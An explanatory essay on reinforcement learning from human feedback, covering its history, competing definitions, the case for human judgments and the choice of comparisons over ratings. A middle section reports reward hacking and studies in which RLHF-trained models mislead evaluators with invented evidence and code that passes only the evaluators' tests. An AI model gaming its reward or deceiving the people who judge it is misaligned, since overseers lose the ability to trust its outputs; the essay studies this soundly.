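# Why RLHF is a paradigm rather than a single algorithm

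## What is RLHF, and what are its four core ideas?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system towards a goal that people can recognise but have not written down. People judge samples of the system's output, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the system then learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and video games. It became famous through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and is still a standard step in turning a raw language model into an assistant.

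Some writers use "RLHF" to mean a three-stage recipe for training language models that ends with a particular optimisation algorithm, while others use it to mean a family of methods that includes this recipe. The choice between these senses depends on which parts of the recipe matter and whether something else could replace them.

### Basic terms

When a language model summarises a news article, the prompt is the article together with the request to summarise it, and the response is the summary. The model gives every possible response a probability and produces one by sampling, a word or a piece of a word at a time, so its summary of the same article can vary. The model is called a policy when viewed as a rule that assigns these probabilities, which training changes.

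One way to train a model to summarise is to give it good summaries. A demonstration is an example of the desired behaviour, here an article paired with a summary written by a person or another model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained model to imitate demonstrations by raising the probability of each word in the written summary given the words before it. SFT does not measure whether one of the model's own summaries is better than another.

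Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from the model's own attempts. The model writes a summary, the summary earns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that highly rewarded summaries become more likely. If $x$ is a prompt drawn from a collection $\rho$, $y$ is a response, $\pi$ is the policy and $r$ is the reward, the aim is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big],$$

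which is the highest average reward over the prompts and over the policy's own responses to them. In a game or a robotics task the problem is harder, because each action changes the situation that the policy faces next, and rewards accumulate over many steps. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, points out, the usual version for language models drops this complication. The prompt comes from a dataset, the whole response counts as one action, and the episode ends with one reward.

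For some tasks, a designer can write $r$ by hand. Lambert's example is a thermostat that earns +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target temperature and 0 otherwise. Nobody has a comparable formula for a good summary. Length and word overlap with the article are easy to compute, but a poor summary can score well on both. RLHF instead gets $r$ from a reward model, a model trained on people's judgments to give any output a numerical score.

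### The loop of 2017

The procedure in its modern form comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint work of OpenAI and DeepMind. They wanted to train agents on Atari games and simulated robots without giving the agents access to the game score or to any other ready-made reward. Their system keeps two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, and updates them through three processes that run side by side:

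1. The policy acts in the game or simulator, and an ordinary RL algorithm updates it to raise the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from this behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person marks one clip as better, marks the two as equal, or declares them impossible to compare, in which case the system discards the pair.
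3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the comparisons gathered so far, on the assumption that the gap between two clips' predicted rewards determines how likely a person is to prefer one of them (the Bradley-Terry model).

The policy produces new behaviour, a person compares examples of it, the comparisons update the reward model, and the updated reward model is used to train the policy. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the people were mostly contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds for an average comparison. To save their time, the system trained several reward models and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. The researchers called this a crude approximation, and it made performance worse on some tasks.

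With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary RL with the true reward on the simulated robotics tasks. Results on Atari, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were more mixed. The human-trained agent beat an agent trained on the real score in the driving game Enduro, but never got past the first level of Qbert. More tellingly, the method also worked for a behaviour that had no reward function. After 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips and land upright.

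Christiano and colleagues wrote that once the reward model supplies the rewards, what remains is a standard RL problem that can be tackled with any algorithm suited to the domain. They used advantage actor-critic (A2C) for the games and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) for the robots. Their one reservation was that the reward keeps changing as the reward model learns, so they favoured algorithms that tolerate such changes.

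### The InstructGPT recipe of 2022

Five years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) adapted the loop to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, not to do what a user asks. The team hired about 40 contractors as labellers and worked in three steps.

1. Labellers wrote demonstrations of good responses, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
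2. For about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine responses from the models. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so one sitting yielded a lot of data. The team then trained a reward model on the comparisons, starting from the fine-tuned model with its last layer removed, so that the output was a single score instead of a next word.
3. The fine-tuned model wrote responses to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an RL algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, raised the probability of the high-scoring ones. A KL penalty, which is a cost that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the model it started from, held the policy near that model.

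The prompts in the last step had no human labels; the reward model replaced the labellers. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the second and third steps can alternate indefinitely, with new comparisons of the latest policy's outputs, but in practice most of their comparisons used outputs from models trained only with supervision.

They called the result InstructGPT. Labellers preferred responses from its largest version to those from a plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training on demonstrations produced part of the gain, and training on comparisons added more. Ouyang and colleagues stated explicitly that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values at large.

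### Four ideas behind the procedure

Both procedures rest on four ideas.

1. *People can judge outputs on tasks that they cannot demonstrate well or capture in a formula.* This is how the loop gets its information about the goal. The people who trained the backflipping robot could not have performed the movement with its body, but they could see which of two attempts looked more like a backflip.
2. *People can compare two outputs more easily and consistently than they can rate one output on a scale.* This settles the form in which judgments enter the loop, and so what the reward model has to predict.
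3. *A reward model fitted to a limited number of judgments can also score outputs that nobody judged.* Without such reward generalisation the method would be unaffordable, since RL needs a reward for every attempt. In the 2017 experiments people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.
4. *Optimising a policy against the learned reward can make it better than the demonstrations it began with.* This is the reason for having an RL stage at all, instead of collecting more demonstrations and stopping there.

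Each of the four ideas is a claim about people or models and can be false for a given task. The division into four is a choice of exposition, and other authors divide RLHF differently. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, count three processes: feedback collection, reward modelling and policy optimisation. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has two components, reward modelling and RL fine-tuning. Those lists name stages of the work, while the four ideas are reasons for doing it that way. The reasons for judging and for comparing are therefore separate here, although both belong to feedback collection.

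### From Tetris to post-training

The ideas appeared at different times. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had a person watch an agent and score its actions. The agent learned a model of those scores and chose whatever action the model rated highest. By its third game of Tetris, it was clearing more than 50 lines on average. *TAMER* already used human judgment to define the goal and a learned model to stand in for the human, but the judgments were ratings rather than comparisons.

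In 2011, two independent papers replaced numerical feedback with preferences. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, date the modern line of work to these papers. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, a robot shows a candidate behaviour and an expert ranks it against earlier ones. The system learns from the rankings to estimate how good a policy is, and the robot uses this estimate to build new candidates. Cheng and colleagues, in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), combined preference learning with RL to widen the kinds of feedback from which an agent can learn. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, explained the motive for using preferences with the example of a robot swarm. An expert can hardly write a reward function for the swarm or demonstrate what it should do, but can often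 still rank what it does.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as *APRIL*, but they applied it at a larger scale. The earlier systems handled about four degrees of freedom and assumed the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features, whereas the 2017 agents learned from raw game screens or controlled bodies with dozens of degrees of freedom.

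Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI extended RLHF to language models in 2019, fine-tuning them to continue text in a given style and to summarise. Further work on summaries followed in 2020. Researchers then used the method to summarise whole books, to answer questions with a web browser, and, in 2022, to train InstructGPT. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. The name "RLHF" is newer than the method. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, it came into use around 2021 and 2022 as an alternative to "preference-based reinforcement learning".

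For a while after that, RLHF was close to a synonym for post-training, which is all the training a language model receives after its initial training on web text. By 2026 it was one part among several. The RLHF Book, the online version of Lambert's textbook, divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning (which includes RLHF), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. Tülu 3, an open 2024 recipe, used all three in sequence, with roughly a million instruction examples, a million preference pairs and ten thousand checkable problems. The training of DeepSeek R1, a 2025 reasoning model, used reward models for general preferences only in the last of its four stages. Some 2026 recipes are more elaborate. The developers of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 each trained around ten specialist models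 and then distilled them into one.

### Competing definitions

In the narrow sense, RLHF is the InstructGPT recipe. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes the standard pipeline as supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and RL, and names PPO as the most widely used algorithm. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, also says most modern RLHF pipelines follow these three stages, with PPO in the last. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, treats the pipeline as standard too, but presents direct preference optimisation (DPO) as an alternative that needs no explicit reward model.

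These are fair accounts of common practice, and their wording ("typically", "most") claims no more than that. But the recipe doesn't work as a definition of RLHF, because requiring both a demonstration stage and PPO would exclude the paper that most authors cite as the origin. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* credits Christiano and colleagues with pioneering the paradigm, yet their agents began from random behaviour and never used PPO.

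Casper and colleagues avoid the problem by defining RLHF as any method that combines their three processes. Their definition requires a separate reward model and an RL step, but pretraining is optional and demonstrations are not included. The type of feedback, the formula for fitting the reward model, and the penalty that constrains the policy can all vary. Casper and colleagues also sort the known faults of RLHF into tractable ones, which better technique could fix, and fundamental ones, which only a method that is "no longer a form of RLHF" could overcome. The definition therefore determines which faults belong to RLHF itself and which belong to one way of doing it.

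Kaufmann and colleagues draw the widest circle. For them RLHF covers the various approaches in which human feedback defines the objective of an RL agent. It takes in preference-based RL, where the feedback is relative, and semi-supervised RL, where the agent receives an absolute judgment on part of its experience. They list ten types of feedback as examples, all of which count as RLHF:

| Feedback type | What the person provides | Older category that includes it |
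|---|---|---|
| Binary trajectory comparisons | A choice between two stretches of behaviour | Preference-based RL |
| Trajectory rankings | An ordering of several stretches | Preference-based RL |
| State preferences | A choice between two situations | Preference-based RL |
| Action preferences | A choice between two possible moves | Preference-based RL |
| Binary critique | A verdict of good or bad | Semi-supervised RL |
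| Scalar feedback | A number | Semi-supervised RL |
| Corrections | An improved version of what the agent did | Neither |
| Action advice | A suggestion of what to do | Neither |
| Implicit feedback | Behaviour with some other purpose, which the system interprets | Neither |
| Natural language | A comment in words | Neither |

Kaufmann and colleagues exclude pure imitation of demonstrations from their survey of RLHF, as well as methods that use human guidance only to speed up learning towards an already specified reward. They count training a policy directly on feedback as RLHF without reward learning, although most of their survey covers methods with a reward model. They present these boundaries as their own reading of current usage, on which the field has not agreed.

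### A test for the word "paradigm"

Several of these authors call RLHF a paradigm, but they use the word loosely. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* applies it to RLHF as a whole and, a few lines later, to two variants, one that uses a fixed dataset of comparisons and one that collects new comparisons during training.

RLHF counts as a paradigm if one can exchange its components while the four ideas, and the reasons for them, still hold. Suppose a team kept the InstructGPT code but replaced the reward model with a formula for word overlap. The policy, PPO, the KL penalty and most of the software would remain. But by this test the team would no longer be doing RLHF, because the reason for asking people is that they can recognise quality that no available formula captures. Replacing PPO with another algorithm that raises the learned reward equally well would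 change more of the code, but it would still be RLHF because the reasons would still hold.

The two procedures described above already give the test something to work on.

| Component | Christiano and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Random | GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning |
| What people judge | Clips of one to two seconds | Written responses |
| Form of judgment | Choice between two | Ranking of four to nine, split into pairs |
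| Timing of judgments | Throughout RL training | Mostly before RL training |
| RL algorithm | A2C or TRPO | PPO |
| Penalty for leaving the starting policy | None | KL penalty |

Every row of the table differs, but the same reasons apply with one adjustment. The 2017 agents had no demonstrations to surpass, so the claim about going beyond them applies only in the looser sense that the robot learned a backflip nobody had shown it. These two papers are easy to place in the same paradigm because they share authors and both use human comparisons, a separate reward model and an RL algorithm. Methods that remove one of those three are harder to place. DPO, for example, has no separate reward model, and other methods replace the human judge with an AI system.

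## Why learn from human judgments instead of demonstrations or a written reward?

RLHF relies on people being able to judge work that they can neither capture in a formula nor demonstrate. Few researchers dispute that some goals are hard to specify or demonstrate, but researchers disagree about how well people can recognise success, particularly when training rewards a system for winning their approval.

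### Goals without a formula

Writing a reward for a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg, two examples from Christiano and colleagues, is difficult for the same reason as writing one for a good summary. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and the robot could score highly on a simple approximation of that function without doing the job.

Attempts to repair a written reward can make this worse, as Kaufmann and colleagues explain. If the only reward is a point for finishing the task, an agent that starts by acting randomly may never earn it, and so has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore also reward intermediate steps, which is called reward shaping. These steps usually accompany success but have no value on their own, and an agent can collect the rewards for them without finishing the task. Other agents have quit a game early to avoid negative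 rewards. Both are cases of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the stated reward but does badly at the intended goal.

### What demonstrations leave out

A system can learn from demonstrations in two ways. Imitation copies the behaviour directly, as supervised fine-tuning does. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the behaviour, then trains a policy on that reward. Neither needs a written reward, but Kaufmann and colleagues list four weaknesses of learning from demonstrations.

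1. *Demonstrations do not pin down the reward.* Many rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour equally good, so it is consistent with any demonstration at all. Human error adds to the ambiguity: if a driver brakes late, the recording doesn't show whether the driver likes braking late or was distracted.
2. *The method needs good demonstrations.* Nobody can easily show a robot how to move if its body has many joints and looks nothing like a human one.
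3. *It struggles to outperform the demonstrator.* If the method assumes that the demonstrator acted well, it will tend to treat the demonstrator's limits as part of the goal.
4. *People often do not demonstrate what they want from a machine.* Someone who drives fast may still want a self-driving car to be cautious.

A judge responds to the machine's own behaviour instead of demonstrating a human version of it, so the judge does not have to be able to perform the task. Judgments have less of an advantage in resolving ambiguity about the reward. A system can choose questions whose answers separate a real preference from noise, but more than one reward will still fit a limited number of answers.

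The case for learning from judgments is weaker where people can easily write demonstrations, as they can for a chat assistant. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) wrote that RLHF mattered little to the commercial value of language models at the time and that imitation worked nearly as well.

### The new behaviours of 2017

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work on tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it, let non-experts do the teaching, scale to large problems, and take little of people's time. Their benchmark games and robotics tasks are relevant to the last three requirements. To test the method on goals that had no reward function, they trained three new behaviours with the same settings as in the benchmark experiments.

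- Hopper, the backflipping robot, learned from its 900 comparisons to do one flip after another.
- Half-Cheetah, another simulated robot, learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons, collected in under an hour.
- In the driving game Enduro, where the score rewards overtaking, an agent learned to keep level with other cars. It needed about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play. It stayed almost exactly even with them for a substantial part of each episode, although changes in the background threw it off.

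The Enduro result is the clearest example of judgments defining a task, because people taught the agent a goal that conflicts with the game's own score. But the evidence for all three behaviours is qualitative. Without a reward function there was no score to report, so the researchers described each goal in words and published videos. They also gave the feedback themselves, so these runs do not show that a non-expert can teach a new behaviour.

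Contractors gave the feedback on most of the benchmark tasks, and their judgments were sometimes more useful than the written reward. When told to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright, they helped it learn faster than an automatic judge that applied the true reward. In the ordinary version of the racing game Enduro, they favoured any progress towards passing another car, so the agent could learn from their feedback before it was able to overtake. The labour was also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

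Poor human judgments may explain why one agent never got past the first level of Qbert, since short clips of that game can be confusing and hard to evaluate. Many goals, unlike a backflip, cannot be recognised in two seconds.

### Is judging easier than producing?

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper who later led alignment work at OpenAI, defended the premise that evaluation is easier than generation, calling it a very general principle. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, though this is unproven. If it is true, there are many problems whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. Sports fans can tell who is winning without being able to play at that level. Shoppers can compare phones they could never build, and employers can assess work in far less time than it takes to do.

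Leike's most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews take about 12 hours altogether. Yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them, so the 77% figure is less impressive than it looks. Committees can also agree on a wrong decision, because reviewers can share a blind spot.

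Leike himself listed exceptions, where judging something is harder than producing it. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot check the contents without laboratory equipment, and low-quality products flood that market. He also warned that outputs designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. If reviewers suspect that code is malicious and so cannot run it, rewriting it may be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

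So the principle is false as a universal law. For example, anyone can write a program that halts, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will halt. Jason Wei claims more modestly in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that *some* tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. His examples include sudoku and a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write but which other people can check quickly. The halting example may not matter much for delegated work, since a client can reject any program that is hard to understand and ask for a simpler one, though this depends on the client noticing a problem.

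John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) that people usually do not notice flaws in the products they buy. He expects that if he researched something in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, carpet or refrigerator, he would usually find flaws that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. The manufacturer had no incentive to fix them because he did not know to look for them when he bought the product. Wentworth expects work delegated to AI to go wrong in the same way, because the people delegating it don't know what to pay attention to.

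One reply to Wentworth's essay was that a buyer with little time needs a keyboard worth having, not the best possible one. Almost any product would look improvable after enough research. Wentworth's examples are also impressions, not measurements. He and Leike are partly applying different standards. Leike's examples show that people can usually pick out useful work, while Wentworth asks whether they can detect hidden defects.

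RLHF needs more than the first of these abilities. A person who compares two summaries only has to say which is better, and may usually be right. But training repeatedly uses these judgments to change what the system produces. If judges consistently miss a flaw, their feedback does not discourage it, and if they overvalue some feature, training will produce more of it.

West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, compared people with models on both abilities. They started from the view that, for people, producing something is usually harder than understanding it, and proposed that generative models differ. If $g$ measures how well someone or something generates on a task $t$, and $u$ measures understanding, their hypothesis is

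$$g(\text{human}, t) = g(\text{model}, t) \;\Rightarrow\; u(\text{human}, t) - u(\text{model}, t) > \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a reasonably large margin. In other words, a person who writes as well as the model should understand the material noticeably better.

One study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets, asking the models both to write answers and to pick the correct answer from several candidates. On 10 of the datasets, at least one of the models did better than people at writing answers but worse than people at picking them. On news summaries, GPT-4 always chose correctly when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People were accurate in both cases.

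These results favour human judges, although the models date from 2023 and the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Less reassuringly, when people in another part of the study compared GPT-4's answers with human-written ones, they often preferred GPT-4's, and many explained that those answers were longer or more elegantly written. People can therefore be good at spotting the correct answer while length and style still influence which one they prefer.

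### When judges approve of wrong answers

People can judge only what they can observe. Christiano and colleagues had to remove a penalty for large torques, the twisting forces in a robot's joints, from their robotics tasks because torque isn't visible in a video. Casper and colleagues describe a system that was supposed to grasp an object with a robotic hand. It learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping to judges who saw only flat images. Casper and colleagues class such problems as tractable because more information would fix them. They consider people's poor judgment of difficult work a fundamental limit, since it persists even with enough information and time. In one experiment they cite, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

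Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what happens when a policy trains against judgments of this kind. Earlier examples of reward hacking were usually obvious. A boat in a video game went round in circles to hit the same target, and a summariser rewarded for word overlap wrote barely readable text. Wen and colleagues looked for errors that people would approve. They distinguished three rewards:

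- $R^{*}$ is correctness, which is what the developers want.
- $R^{\text{human}}$ is the verdict of a person with limited time.
- $R^{\text{train}}$ is the cheap automatic substitute for that verdict, which the policy maximises.

If $R^{\text{train}}$ has the same weaknesses as $R^{\text{human}}$, training can raise human approval without improving $R^{*}$.

The first task was answering questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with PPO against two reward models in separate runs. One had learned from people's verdicts on such arguments, and the other from general preferences collected by Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For the second task, programming, the reward was a written rule rather than a model trained on human judgments. The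 rule gave 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise, which imitated human evaluators, who had relied on a few simple tests in a pilot study.

The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, who could read the passage and had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who could run each program and had ten minutes to judge it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. After RLHF, correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but the evaluators approved outputs more often and made more mistakes.

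| Setting | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Lack of effort does not explain the evaluators' mistakes. Programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's outputs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them. After RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, their invented evidence was more convincing, and its programs were harder to read. In one example, the RLHF model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. When Wen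 and colleagues trained on correctness itself, the model became more accurate and its errors misled people far less often.

The study seemed to show that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and argued that the study's RLHF setup was not ordinary. During training on the question-answering task, the policy received only the beginning of each passage. According to a check with GPT-4o, between 86% and 88% of the examples did not contain enough text to determine the answer. The reward model received no passage, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not tell whether it was true.

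Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the general reward model. They supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model that could fit them, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had gone from about 52% to about 50%, which is chance for two answers. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but the choice of model or prompt also affected the result.

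In their re-examination, Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming setting, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such faults accounted for most of the effect there. Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a second version of the critique. They argued that many companies also truncate their training data, and that withholding the passage simulates judges who have no time to check a long text. But the human judges in Wen and colleagues' study could at least consult the passage.

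The experiment still supports the narrower conclusion that a policy trained against a judge that cannot check the answer can become more persuasive to people without becoming more accurate. Citing the study does not show how often this happens in well-built systems. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), for example, presents the 9.4-point rise in approval as evidence that RLHF creates an illusion of better performance, but that number comes from the setting that Chandna and colleagues reran.

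*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF and counted four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (misleading people with true statements). After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top rating from evaluators, a 48% increase, but all four kinds of language became more common on the Marketplace benchmark. The counts don't measure how often this language deceived anyone.

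In all these cases, checking the answer takes effort. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that somebody has to look up the references to tell whether an answer is sourced or only looks sourced, and preference training usually leaves out this step. Chandna and colleagues also accept that there is an incentive to mislead, and say that it has already affected commercial products, although those products were optimised for feedback from users rather than hired annotators.

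### Christiano's reasons for working on RLHF

Christiano had expected problems of this kind. In his 2023 essay, he wrote that the simplest plausible strategies for aligning AI have people evaluate a system's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, then train the system to act in ways that earn high evaluations. He warned that consequences are hard to evaluate, and that a system might behave well until people can no longer detect or correct misbehaviour in time. He thought simple versions of the strategy might be unworkable.

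Christiano worked on RLHF anyway because many of the proposed remedies have the same basic structure, in which the system learns from labour-intensive evaluations of its actions. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people to evaluate work that they could not assess alone. Both still need a way to learn a reward from a limited number of these evaluations. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers Christiano spoke to thought even this was impractical, so they took little interest in the harder problems. He first considered demonstrating RLHF with feedback generated by an algorithm, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people.

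Critics argue that RLHF makes AI more profitable and so brings dangerous capabilities sooner. They also argue that it hides problems, because it removes behaviour that looks bad and leaves behaviour that only looks good. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train a model with a weak judge and have a stronger judge check the results. He thought RLHF made it easier to produce and study realistic cases of misled judges. He did not claim that every improvement to RLHF makes AI safer, and he asked researchers to show which important failure their work addresses.

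Leike's position depends on whether better-equipped judges can keep up with the systems they evaluate. He cited an encouraging early result in which people who had a model's critiques found 50% more flaws than people working alone. But the model was not superhuman and the task was not hard for people, so the result doesn't show how much such help would achieve on work that people cannot assess themselves.

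## Why ask for comparisons instead of ratings?

The two main ways for people to report a judgment are to rate each response on a fixed scale, for example from 1 to 7, or to choose the better of two responses. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* describes training on relative orderings as common practice in RLHF, with ratings often collected as extra information. The usual reason is that people apply rating scales differently. The drawback is that a plain comparison shows which response is better but not by how much. Many experiments support using comparisons, but some favour ratings.

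### The calibration problem

Suppose two raters score summaries from 1 to 7, and both think summary A is slightly better than summary B. The strict rater would give A a 4 and B a 3. The lenient rater would give A a 7 and B a 6. If the strict rater sees only A and the lenient rater sees only B, the dataset contains a 4 for A and a 6 for B. A reward model trained on the pooled ratings will score B higher, although both raters prefer A.

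Comparisons avoid this error because the same person judges both responses. If $q(y)$ is the quality of response $y$, a simple model of the score from rater $k$ is

$$s_k(y) = a_k + b_k\,q(y) + \text{noise},$$

where $a_k$ is the rater's leniency and $b_k$, a positive number, is how widely the rater spreads scores. When one rater scores both summaries, the difference is

$$s_k(A) - s_k(B) = b_k\,[\,q(A) - q(B)\,] + \text{noise}.$$

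The leniency cancels out. A comparison asks only whether this difference is positive or negative, so $b_k$ hardly matters either.

Standardising the ratings partly corrects for differences between raters. The researcher subtracts each rater's average score and divides by the spread of that rater's scores, which removes $a_k$ and $b_k$. But this needs many ratings from each person, and it assumes that everyone received responses of similar quality. If the lenient rater did get better summaries, standardising would erase a true difference. It also fails if a rater becomes stricter during the day.

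Even specialists can differ widely in how they use a rating scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts scored Chinese paintings from 1 to 5. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) from 10% to 81%, even though every expert had a side panel of reference paintings illustrating the score levels. The experts worked on three different sets of paintings, which may explain some of the gap in averages, but probably not so wide a range in the use of extreme scores.

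Comparisons don't remove differences in taste. If one person values brevity and another values detail, they will disagree about two summaries whether they rate them or compare them.

### Information and noise

A choice between two responses carries at most $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit of information, while a rating on a seven-point scale carries at most $\log_2 7 \approx 2.8$ bits. Rankings narrow the gap but do not close it. When the InstructGPT labellers ranked nine responses at once, each ranking produced 36 pairs, but the pairs were not independent. Nine responses have $9!$ possible orders, so the whole ranking carries at most $\log_2 9! \approx 18.5$ bits, compared with 25.3 for nine separate ratings.

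It might seem that comparisons could never beat ratings. Anyone can turn two ratings into a comparison by checking which is higher, but nobody can recover the two ratings from the comparison. Processing data cannot add information to it, a result known in information theory as the data processing inequality.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues showed in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) that this argument fails for human judges. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small jobs for pay. Each task had 100 participants, randomly assigned either to give numbers or to compare pairs of the same items. To compare the two formats fairly, the researchers converted the numbers into comparisons and counted a tie as half an error.

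| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, ratings | Median time, comparisons | Median time, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
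| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparisons had a lower error rate in every task. The data processing inequality would apply only if people compared two items by scoring each and checking which score was higher. Shah and colleagues concluded that people do not compare items this way.

The tasks most like RLHF, judging taglines and search results, had fairly small gaps of two and five percentage points. These tasks had no correct answers, so "error" means disagreement between participants. If grouping the questions in pairs meant people gave fewer answers, the times overstate the advantage of comparisons.

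Less noise per answer does not guarantee a better estimate, since each comparison also carries less information. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out how accurately each format can recover the quality of $d$ items from a budget of $n$ judgments. For ratings, they assumed that each score equals the item's quality plus random noise with variance $\sigma_c^2$. Each item receives $n/d$ ratings, and averaging them gives a mean squared error per item of

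$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}.$$

For comparisons, they assumed that a person picks the item with the higher quality after noise with variance $\sigma_o^2$ has been added to the difference. This is the Thurstone model, a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model. If the comparisons cover all pairs equally and $n$ is large enough, the best achievable worst-case error lies between two bounds:

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \;\le\; \text{error} \;\le\; \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}.$$

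The number $\kappa$ depends on how far apart the items can be relative to the noise. It is at most 1/4, and it shrinks when the items are far apart, because people then choose the same item almost every time and their choices provide little information about the size of the gap.

Both errors are proportional to $d/n$, so doubling the number of judgments halves the error in either format. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) extended the analysis to a broader class of models that includes Bradley-Terry and again found the same scaling, apart from constant factors. Having more data or more items therefore doesn't favor either format, and the choice depends on how noisy each kind of judgment is.

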